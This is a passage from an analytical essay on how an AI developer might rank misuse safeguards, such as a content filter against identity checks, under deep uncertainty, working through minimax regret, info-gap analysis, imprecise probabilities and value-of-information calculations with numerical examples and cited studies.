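| 20% | +2,500 | +2,900 | +3,300 |
| 50% | +400 | +1,400 | +2,400 |
| 80% | −1,700 | −100 | +1,500 |

If failure means a regret above $1 billion, the filter fails in six scenarios and the checks fail in one. The checks fail only when the threat is large, novices cause most of the harm, and the filter stops nearly all of them. With dozens of uncertain inputs, nobody could spot such a pattern by reading a table, so analysts use statistical algorithms to find short descriptions of the conditions under which an option fails.

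The revised option is usually adaptive, meaning the developer acts now, watches for stated warning signs and has a response ready. Over ten years, keeping the filter in the severe state would forgo $37.6 billion compared with the checks, and keeping the checks in the ordinary state would forgo $2.6 billion compared with the filter. If the developer could recognise which state it was in after one year and switch at no extra cost, those losses would fall to $3.76 billion and $260 million. Starting with the checks would still be the safer plan. But Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice.

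### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of whether the river could meet their needs until 2060, and they used Robust Decision Making to find the weak points in their plans. They combined many projections of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would be operated, which gave 23,508 futures. A computer model simulated the river month by month in each one. Among other things, the analysts checked whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

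Under existing management, the downstream states were in trouble if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the average over an eight-year drought fell below 13 million. (An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers an acre one foot deep.) The participants then assembled four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulations, a manager started the next project on the list whenever lake levels or recent flows fell below set triggers.

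In futures with declining supply, the two portfolios that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. Another, with more environmental measures, cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. Keeping existing management caused the most regret in dry futures, and building everything regardless caused the most regret in wet ones, while the adaptive plans did tolerably in both. But in many plausible futures no portfolio was enough. The states have since gone ahead with the measures that carried the least regret.

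The study is good evidence that parties with competing interests can use the method to agree on first steps. It doesn't show that those steps were better than the ones an expected-value analysis would have recommended. The analysts had an established model of the river and long records of its flow, but an AI developer has nothing comparable for misuse.

### Minimax regret and the worst case

Robust Decision Making leaves the parties to decide how to score robustness. Two older rules choose an option without using any probabilities.

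The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule that Manski recommends, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Abraham Wald's worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the option whose worst possible result is best, without comparing the options within each scenario.

| | Filter | Identity checks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest regret | $3,760M | $260M | Identity checks |
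| Lowest net benefit | $560M | $300M | Filter |
| Most deaths remaining | 786 | 400 | Identity checks |

Some analysts divide regret by the best achievable result, because losing $100 matters more when the most one could have made was $200 than when it was $1 million. The checks are still the best choice on this measure, but by a smaller margin. Their greatest relative regret is 46%, compared with 66% for the filter.

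The worst-case rule gives opposite results in the last two rows because the worst case is a different state in each. Net benefit measures improvement over having no safeguard, so it is lowest in the ordinary state, where there is little harm to prevent. Remaining harm is highest in the severe state. Adding the safeguards' costs to the remaining deaths, as in the dominance tests, doesn't remove the contradiction.

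Applying the worst-case rule to net benefit can lead to choosing no safeguard at all, which is another reason for a developer that fears catastrophe to look at remaining harm instead. Suppose the developer adds a scenario in which nobody attacks. The worst-case net benefit is then minus $200 million for the filter, minus $300 million for the checks and zero for no safeguard. Under the rule, the developer would choose no safeguard, however many people might die in the other scenarios.

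Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares options within the same state, so the harm expected without a safeguard cancels out. In the ordinary state, the remaining deaths and costs total $440 million with the filter and $700 million with the checks, a difference of the same $260 million.

### Ben-Haim's info-gap method

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a method that starts from a best estimate and a requirement. An info-gap, according to Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. The analyst lets the true values stray further and further from the estimates and finds how large the errors can get before an option might miss the requirement:

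robustness = the largest error *h* at which the option still meets the requirement, even if every error up to that size is as unfavourable as possible

The most robust option ranks first. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, pairs robustness with an opportunity function, which addresses the windfalls that favourable errors might bring.

Suppose the developer's best estimate is the ordinary state, with 80 deaths from novices and 20 from skilled attackers, and the developer requires that no more than 100 deaths a year remain. If harm from each group could exceed its estimate by up to the same fraction *h*, as many as 24(1 + *h*) deaths remain with the filter and 40(1 + *h*) with the checks. The filter meets the requirement until harm exceeds the estimates by 317%, and the checks until it exceeds them by 150%, so the filter ranks first.

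But the developer may trust its estimate for skilled attackers much less. If harm from skilled attackers could exceed the estimate by a fraction 10*h*, and harm from novices by *h*, up to 24 + 168*h* deaths remain with the filter and 40 + 112*h* with the checks. The filter now tolerates an *h* of 45% and the checks 54%, so the checks rank first. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes Sprenger's warning that how error is measured is likely to affect the result, and that even standard works on the method often do not discuss this choice.

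In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich mainly objects that the method is local and that it is Wald's rule under another name. The first objection is serious for AI misuse. In the severe state, skilled attackers cause 49 times as many deaths as the developer estimated. Both safeguards miss the requirement at much smaller errors, so the method can't show which would be better in that state. As for the second objection, an info-gap analyst does look for the worst result within each size of error, but doesn't have to decide in advance how large the errors can be. Ben-Haim (2012) compares the two ideas of robustness and explains that robust choices made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets too. Whether that holds here depends on whether the developer has measured its errors sensibly.

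### First attempts on frontier AI

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making as an alternative to planning around contested forecasts. The paper proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a set of scenarios, so that a public authority could look for gaps before a crisis. The proposal is about coordination and doesn't rank safeguards.

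Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) went further and ran a pilot in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They collected 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, and 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks. They rated 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice, and ranked them under five decision rules, one of which counted only the worst scenarios.

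Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32%, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative because so few people did the rating. If the rules still agreed in a fuller study, a government could start preparing before it had settled its attitude to risk. But the pilot compares what states can do once a crisis has begun, not safeguards that a developer could install, and its three-point scales could not show what either safeguard costs per death averted.

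### Who chooses the scenarios

The 18 scenarios favoured the checks partly because of the values chosen for the novices' share of harm. Those values were 20%, 50% and 80%, but 70%, 80% and 90% would not be obviously unreasonable either. With the second set, the filter would have the higher net benefit in 11 of the 18 scenarios. Minimax regret would also favour the filter, whose greatest regret would be $1,800 million, against $2,400 million for the checks.

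Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. In their own pilot, they chose scenarios to cover combinations of predetermined features, such as whether the harm is intended. They concede that when scenarios have no explicit weights, the mix of scenarios acts as a set of weights.

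Lempert and colleagues recommend starting with too many scenarios rather than too few, and removing implausible ones later. They also propose using a computer to search for futures in which the favoured strategy does badly. The search makes it harder for an analyst to hide an inconvenient case, but it covers only the possibilities in the model, and a rival model of misuse might include others.

### When an unlikely scenario decides

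Under minimax regret, a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one that is almost certain. Suppose the developer adds a scenario in which forged documents let everyone past the identity checks, and attackers would cause 1,000 deaths, 80% of them through novices. The filter would have a net benefit of $7,400 million, and the checks would lose $300 million, their full cost. The checks' greatest regret would rise to $7,700 million, and the filter would now rank first. With the other two scenarios kept at 70 to 30, the filter would rank first by expected value only if the new scenario had a chance above about 11%.

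Savage recognised this fault. According to Lempert and colleagues, he also observed that the rule gives a view the same weight however many people hold it, and that participants can manipulate the result by misreporting their beliefs. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for a strategy with small regret over a wide range of futures, instead of strictly minimising the largest regret, and state openly where that strategy would do badly. They allow probabilities late in the analysis, once only a few important uncertainties remain, and then ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

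This repair is sensible, but the approach was attractive because it didn't depend on probabilities, and the repair gives up much of that advantage. A developer that asks whether forged documents are more than 11% likely is comparing expected values again, though it may use a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### A third option can reverse the first two

Regret depends on the best available option, so adding an option can change how the others rank even if nobody would choose the new one. The figures here are net benefits, in millions of dollars, for three hypothetical safeguards.

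| Safeguard | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Greatest regret, A and B only | Greatest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| B | 300 | 450 | 200 | 400 |
| C | 700 | 0 | – | 450 |

With only A and B on the list, B ranks first. Adding C raises the best possible result in the first scenario from 500 to 700, which raises B's greatest regret to 400. A now ranks first, B second and C last.

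A defender can say regret should work this way. Lempert and colleagues value the measure because people want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight beside the available alternatives, and C is a new alternative. That is reasonable for a person looking back on a choice, but less comforting to a regulator, because a company selling A could get it approved by proposing C. The regulator could instead set an absolute standard, such as a net benefit of at least $250 million in every scenario. B meets that standard and A doesn't, whether or not C is proposed, but the regulator would have to justify the $250 million threshold.

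This kind of reversal cannot happen to the filter and the identity checks in the two original states. A third safeguard would need a net benefit above $4,060 million in the ordinary state to put the filter first, but preventing every death in that state is worth only $1,000 million.

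## The view that some safeguards cannot be ranked

The developer puts the chance of the severe state at 30% and the colleague puts it at 3%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. On this view, they should accept that the evidence supports only a range, say from 1% to 30%. The identity checks have the higher expected net benefit if the chance is above 6.5%, and the content filter does if it is below. Since the range includes values on both sides of 6.5%, neither safeguard is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either.

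### The case for a range

The philosopher Adam Elga rejects this view, but his paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives a good example of why people hold it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nothing in the evidence favours 54% over 18% or 91%. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, however, the evidence does support a specific probability of heads. Supporters think a belief should be only as exact as the evidence behind it, so for the toothpaste they might give a range from 10% to 80%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is a standard work on the subject, considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision.

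A developer who can't state an exact probability may still have one in mind, and would need better introspection to identify it. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) warns against confusing this with a case where the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, even for a reasoner with no human limitations. In the second case, averaging 30% and 3% to get 16.5% hides the fact that nobody has grounds for any of the three figures.

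A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that many people already reason this way. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Levi allows both choices, since the evidence supports any probability for black from zero to two thirds and people need not use the same one for both.

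In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley drops the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options. In his theory, one option ranks above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set being considered.

### Incomparable and equal

If two safeguards were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would put it ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that incomparable options can remain incomparable after such an improvement. Suppose the filter's supplier cuts its price by $10 million a year. The checks now overtake the filter at 6.7% instead of 6.5%, which is still well inside the range, so the two remain incomparable.

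Larger improvements may not be enough either. The checks would have to become $220 million a year cheaper to be better across the whole range. The filter would have to become $946 million cheaper, which is more than it costs, so it wouldn't rank first even if it were free.

The ends of the range are guesses too, and they can change the ranking. If the lower end were 7% instead of 1%, the checks would rank first. But the developer only has to judge whether the evidence rules out everything on one side of 6.5%, which doesn't require knowing the exact ends.

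### Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules. All of them begin by removing statewise dominated options, which in the example are the rival identity system and installing nothing.

Interval dominance discards an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Maximality discards an option if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. E-admissibility keeps only options with the highest expected value at at least one probability in the set. Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

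When the only options are the filter and the checks, the first three rules eliminate neither, and maxmin picks the filter. Adding options shows how the rules differ. One is the cheaper filter from the dominance tests. Another is an account-monitoring system that costs $250 million a year. Novices get past it with probability 0.25 and skilled attackers with probability 0.65. Its net benefit is $420 million in the ordinary state and $3,330 million in the severe state.

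| Option | Expected net benefit at 1% | At 30% | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $574M | $974M | Keep | Keep | Keep | Choose |
| Cheaper filter | $544M | $962M | Keep | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Account monitoring | $449M | $1,293M | Keep | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| Identity checks | $354M | $1,920M | Keep | Keep | Keep | Discard |

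Interval dominance discards nothing here because all the intervals overlap. It even keeps the cheaper filter, although that filter is worse than the original at every probability from 1% to 30%. Troffaes considers the rule useful mainly as a quick first step.

Account monitoring is never the best option. The filter is better when the chance of the severe state is below 9.2%, and the checks are better when it is above 4.8%. But no single option is better than monitoring across the whole range, so monitoring remains acceptable under maximality. Troffaes gives an argument for discarding such options. If the developer tossed a coin to choose between the filter and the checks, the expected net benefit would be $430 million in the ordinary state and $3,820 million in the severe state, more than monitoring provides in either state.

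Maxmin ranks the two safeguards, but as with Wald's worst-case rule, the ranking depends on how outcomes are measured. It favors the filter when the measure is net benefit, where maxmin amounts to assuming a 1% chance of the severe state. It favors the checks when the measure is remaining deaths plus cost, because maxmin then amounts to assuming a 30% chance, and the greatest expected loss is $2,726 million with the filter and $1,780 million with the checks.

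The reason lies in maxmin's axioms, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) discusses. Maxmin preserves the order of the options when the analyst adds the same amount to every figure, across all options and states. Switching from net benefit to total loss changes the figures by 100 deaths in the ordinary state and 1,000 in the severe state, so the order can change. Maximality and E-admissibility don't have this problem, because they depend only on the differences between options.

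Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a less pessimistic version of maxmin in 1982. They grade each probability by how reliable it is and apply maxmin only to those that are reliable enough. If the developer decided that no estimate below 10% was reliable enough, the checks would rank higher on net benefit, with a lowest expected value of $840 million compared with $698 million for the filter. The ranking would depend on how reliable the developer required an estimate to be.

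### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's main objection concerns two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person knows they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and puts the chance of rain at 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking only if that chance is below 60%, and bet B only if it is above 40%. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore allow the person to refuse each bet, and so pass up a free $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that, and concludes that both rules are wrong.

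A developer that follows maximality could lose money in a similar way. Suppose it pays $200 million a year for the filter and swaps it for the checks. Later it swaps back to the same filter, which now costs $210 million a year. Maximality allows both swaps, yet they leave the developer $10 million a year worse off, whichever state it is in.

A stricter rule could forbid this, for example by having the developer always use the midpoint of its range, 15.5%, and install the checks. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of using a range, because evidence too thin to support an exact probability can't support an exact price for a bet either.

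Elga also considers ways to forbid refusing both bets while leaving each one optional when offered alone. One is that refusing bet A should narrow the person's range for rain to between 60% and 80%, which would make bet B attractive, but then their opinion about the weather would change without new evidence. Others are that the person should plan to take bet B if they refuse bet A, or should avoid irrational sequences of acts as well as irrational acts. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same possible payoffs for her whether or not she has refused bet A, so the refusal gives her no reason to treat bet B differently.

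Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that the argument does not rule out maxmin. A person who follows maxmin and thinks ahead will see that taking bet A leads to taking bet B and a certain $5, while refusing bet A leads to refusing bet B and gaining nothing, so they will take both. However, maxmin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

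In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz follows the philosopher Sarah Moss in looking for the answer in the person's state of mind instead of a new rule. Moss suggests that someone who has to act on an imprecise belief must identify with a precise one. The developer could adopt 10% as a working figure for this year's decisions while still believing only that the chance is between 1% and 30%. This would prevent both kinds of loss. It also avoids Elga's complaint about midpoints, because the developer doesn't pretend that the evidence requires 10%. But the developer would have to explain why it chose 10% and not 5%, since 5% would reverse the ranking.

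Another reply is to judge whole plans before starting. Taking both bets is better than refusing both whatever the probability, so maximality applied to plans rules out refusing both. But Huntley and Troffaes show in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* that under interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility, what a plan may include at a later step can depend on options that are no longer open. Only a rule that ranks every option avoids this. This dependence is more of a problem for Sally, who has no reason to care about bets she has already refused, than for a public agency, which people expect to explain why this year's decision differs from last year's.

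### When learning widens the range

New evidence can also make a probability less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose the developer starts with an exact 10% chance of the severe state, so the checks rank first. It then finds that the online forums where skilled attackers talk have gone quiet. On one theory, attackers go quiet when they have found a method that works and chat freely otherwise. On a rival theory, they boast when they have found one and go quiet when they haven't. The developer can say only that the first theory has a probability between 20% and 80%, whichever state is true.

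If the first theory has a probability of 80%, quiet forums raise the chance of the severe state to 31%. If the probability is 20%, they lower it to 3%. The developer's estimate has gone from exactly 10% to a range of 3% to 31%, so the two safeguards can no longer be ranked. Busy forums would have produced the same range.

The philosopher Roger White takes this as a sign that imprecise probabilities are flawed. He argues that if the developer knows its range will widen whatever it finds, it should have the wide range already. A reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that each probability distribution in the developer's set behaves normally, and those that make the severe state more likely when the forums are quiet make it less likely when they are busy. The two results produce the same range for the severe state but different sets of distributions, so the developer hasn't learned the same thing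 in both cases. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories.

This answers White's objection logically, but a practical problem remains. Maximality now allows the developer to install the filter whether the forums are quiet or busy. Yet before it looked at the forums, the checks were worth $142 million a year more than the filter at every probability in the set. As with Elga's bets, the developer can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance what it will do after each result.

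If the range is very wide, the developer might learn nothing from evidence. Ordinary evidence will never narrow a range from 0% to 100%, because it can't change a probability of 0% or 100%. But it could settle the ranking if the range ran from 1% to 30%. Evidence about seven times as likely in the severe state as in the ordinary state would lift the lower end above 6.5% and put the checks first. Evidence a little over six times as likely in the ordinary state as in the severe state would bring the upper end below 6.5% and put the filter first.

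### How far incomparability could spread

So far, every safeguard on the developer's list has been clearly better than nothing, even where two were incomparable. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that incomparability may extend much further. He compares two charities. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children, at about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, by GiveWell's 2018 estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation would seem the easy choice for anyone who wants to do the most good.

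Mogensen's argument depends on indirect effects. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Any of these changes might slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Even a tiny change in that risk would outweigh the direct benefits of either charity, because so many people could live in the future. Mogensen thinks the evidence on these effects is so poor that at least one reasonable probability distribution favours Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality does not require a person who cares only about the total good to prefer the bed nets.

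Safeguards also have indirect effects. A filter may slow vaccine research by blocking biologists' questions, or it may make a developer's rivals take safety more seriously. Suppose such effects could be worth anything from minus $600 million to plus $600 million a year. At the lowest probability in the developer's range, the filter's expected net benefit before counting these effects is only $574 million. Counting them could make the filter worse than no safeguard, so the developer couldn't say that it was worth installing.

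Mogensen doesn't claim to have proved that beliefs must be so spread out. The argument relies partly on intuition, and no accepted theory specifies how wide a range a given body of evidence requires. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. The result also depends on the decision rule. A family planning charity might do more good than Make-A-Wish if population growth turned out to be harmful. If there were always some better alternative, though not always the same one, E-admissibility would rule out Make-A-Wish even though maximality would not.

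Later responses are divided. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, written in 2024, argues that the paper still understates how deep the uncertainty goes and doesn't argue directly for maximality. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends the underlying idea of suspending judgement, which it distinguishes from adjusting for errors in a model or distrusting exact numbers. By contrast, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares the title *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* with Elga's paper, endorses Elga's conclusion and so dismisses cluelessness arguments that depend on imprecise probabilities. This dismissal is too quick, because Elga has conceded that one of the rules escapes the objection.

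Mogensen's argument is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, including everyone who will ever live. But a regulator with a duty to reduce deaths from AI misuse can leave most indirect effects to other institutions. It can therefore rank safeguards for its own purposes, though the one it ranks first may not be best for the world.

### Acting without a ranking

Critics also say that a developer who can't rank two safeguards will be unable to act, because the rules don't determine which one to install. A supporter can reply that the developer can still choose one without ranking it above the other. Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities, concedes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

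Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two standards for a decision. A choice is objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, which in their model means that it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. It is subjectively rational if others can't convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. They compare this to the difference between a criminal court, which must acquit unless the evidence is compelling, and a civil court, which has to find for one side or the other. Similarly, a regulator that wants to force every company to replace its filter with identity checks might have to meet the objective standard. The developer, which has to install something this year, only has to meet the subjective one.

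The developer can first discard the options its rule excludes, which under E-admissibility leaves the filter and the checks. To choose between them, Levi suggests security as one test, which favors the option with the better worst case, though the developer would have to say whether it was measuring net benefit or deaths remaining. It could also use minimax regret, or a practical consideration such as how easily it could remove the safeguard later. Such a test or consideration can settle the choice without making one safeguard better than the other. The developer should write down which one it used and keep to it until the evidence changes, since otherwise it could switch back and forth between the safeguards and lose money each time.

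According to Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, an uncertainty-averse decision-maker leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every distribution. This doesn't excuse the developer from acting, because even the checks beat having no safeguard by at least $354 million a year across the range. Once the developer has installed the filter, though, it must keep it under this rule. That prevents wasteful swapping, but a person who applied the rule to Elga's bets one at a time would refuse both.

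Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to the status quo can also prevent a society from learning whether something new is better. The paper explores adaptive diversification, in which a planner gives different people different treatments and adjusts the shares as results come in. The developer could put half its users behind the filter and half behind the checks. But attackers might be able to choose their group, which patients usually can't. Skilled attackers would look for accounts behind the filter and novices for accounts behind the checks, so each kind of attacker would face the safeguard that was worse at stopping them.

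Installing both safeguards for everyone avoids this problem, if the developer can find the staff. Assuming independence, as in the dominance tests, the pair has a net benefit of $404 million in the ordinary state and $6,356 million in the severe state. It is better than the checks alone in both states, so the developer can rule out using the checks alone. But the pair is better than the filter alone only if the chance of the severe state is above 3.4%. The developer's range includes chances lower than this, and the colleague's estimate is 3%, though at 3% the filter's advantage over the pair is only about $19 million a year.

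## The view that learning should come before ranking

The developer and the colleague can't agree on the chance of the severe state, but each can calculate how much it would be worth to find out which state they are in. On this view, they should make that calculation before arguing further about the ranking. If finding out is worth more than it costs, the developer should pay for it, and may sometimes do better with a safeguard that yields evidence than with one that removes more risk.

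### What an answer is worth

At a 30% chance of the severe state, the developer will install the identity checks, whose expected loss is 0.7 × $260 million, or $182 million a year. Finding out the state would remove that loss, because the developer could switch to the content filter if the state turned out to be ordinary. Analysts call this amount the expected value of perfect information. In general,

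value of perfect information = probability-weighted average of the best net benefit in each state − highest expected net benefit now

Here the first term is $2,102 million and the second is $1,920 million. *Value of Information* (2017) credits the measure to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who set it out in 1961. Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because that also depends on the consequences.

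Partial information settles one uncertain quantity and leaves the others open:

value of partial information = probability-weighted average of the highest expected net benefit after each possible answer − highest expected net benefit now

Learning how likely a novice is to bypass the filter would be worth nothing to the developer, because no answer would change the choice. Even if the developer learned that the filter stopped every novice, the filter's expected net benefit would rise only from $974 million to $1,036 million, still far below the checks' $1,920 million.

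The chance that a skilled attacker bypasses the filter matters more. Suppose the developer's figure of 0.8 is an average, with a 90% chance that the true value is 0.85 and a 10% chance that it is 0.35. At 0.35, the filter's expected net benefit would be $2,360 million, which is $440 million more than that of the checks. Learning the true value would therefore be worth $44 million a year, because it offers a 10% chance of gaining $440 million.

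Learning both the state and the skilled attackers' bypass probability is worth about $202 million. This is less than the sum of their separate values, $182 million and $44 million, because in the ordinary state the filter is the better choice whatever the bypass probability. Griffin shows that the order of studies can matter, since a cheap early study may make an expensive later one unnecessary. If the bypass study cost $30 million, the developer would do best to learn the state first and pay for the bypass study only if the state was severe.

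Most studies give an imperfect answer. To value such a study, the analyst uses the formula for partial information but replaces the answers with the study's possible results. Subtracting the study's cost from this value gives the expected net benefit of sampling, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* suggests choosing the sample size that maximises it.

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) notes that a sample can never be worth more than perfect information about the same quantity. It can be worth much less. Suppose a survey of online forums identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, whichever state is true. If it indicates the ordinary state, the chance of the severe state falls from 30% to 9.7%. That is still above the 6.5% threshold for installing the checks, so the developer would install them whatever the survey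 found, and the survey is worth nothing. A survey with 90% accuracy could lower the chance to 4.5%, which would change the developer's choice, so it is worth $51 million. A survey must be at least about 86% accurate to have any value to this developer.

### Safeguards that yield evidence

A developer can learn about attackers from some of its safeguards. Logging and case review involve recording suspicious conversations and having staff work out who was asking and how much they already knew, which gives evidence about the number of attempts and how skilled the attackers are. A bounty programme pays outsiders who find a way past a safeguard. This gives evidence about bypass probabilities but not about how many real attackers there are. With staged access, the developer gives a few users a risky capability first and widens access if their records show no signs of misuse, though a patient attacker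 can wait for the last stage.

Blocking users can prevent a developer from learning what they intended. When a filter refuses a user's first question, the developer doesn't see the follow-up, which might have shown whether the user was a student or someone planning to poison people. When identity checks turn people away, the developer can't tell attackers from customers who value their privacy.

The attempts a filter records are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 novices and 50 skilled attackers try to misuse the model. The filter stops 90 of the novices and 10 of the skilled attackers, so 10% of the attackers in its log are skilled, when the true share is 33%. The developer could correct for this if it knew how often each group gets past the filter. But if skilled attackers got past 95% of the time instead of 80%, the same 10 blocks would mean there were 200 of them, not 50. A developer that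 trusts the log will overrate the filter, because the log leaves out the attackers the filter is worst at stopping.

Tests before release can have a similar blind spot. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing each model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and the second estimates how well they hold. A model that refuses every dangerous request might be harmless or very dangerous without its safeguards, and the second test alone can't show which. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI for reporting both results for its o1 model, but found that companies rarely did so.

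### A year of logging

Suppose the developer could install a logging system instead of the checks. It costs $250 million a year and averts 50 deaths in the ordinary state and 300 in the severe state. It removes less risk than the checks in both states, but assume that after a year the developer will know which state it is in. A real log would give weaker evidence.

The logging system's net benefit is $250 million in the ordinary state and $2,750 million in the severe state, an average of $1,000 million. A developer that chooses it over the checks therefore gives up $920 million in the first year. From the second year, the developer knows whether the filter or the checks are better and can use the better one. This knowledge is worth an average of $182 million a year, so the developer needs just over five of these later years to recover the $920 million.

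A separate study that gave the same answer would be much better value. The developer could run the checks during the study and lose no protection. If the study cost less than $182 million, it would pay for itself within one year of use.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows what a separate study can achieve. It tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

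The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The result is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than it seems, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

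Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the wet lab study were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the study's participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

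The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The range of their forecasts also narrowed notably. Some of that narrowing may have come from copying, since people who see others' forecasts can move towards the middle without learning anything about outbreaks.

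### Whether the trial would change a ranking

The forecasters' median estimate fell by a third. They were estimating the risk of an outbreak from any human cause, so applying the same fall to the worked example gives only a rough guide.

The checks still rank first if the developer cuts its chance of the severe state by a third, from 30% to 20%, and the filter still ranks first if the colleague makes the same cut, from 3% to 2%. A cut of a third would change the ranking only for someone who started between 6.5% and 9.7%. For a developer that ranks by the average ratio, where the reversal point is 16%, that range is 16% to 24%.

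If the expected harm in both states instead falls by a third, the ranking by average ratio can't change. For the ranking by net benefit, the reversal point rises from 6.5% to 7.7%, so again few people would switch.

The trial tested novices, so it arguably bears most on the harm they cause. Less harm from novices favours the checks, but the checks would come first on the average ratio only if the deaths novices cause in the ordinary state fell from 80 a year to fewer than 8. A fall of a third would leave 53, so the checks would still not come first.

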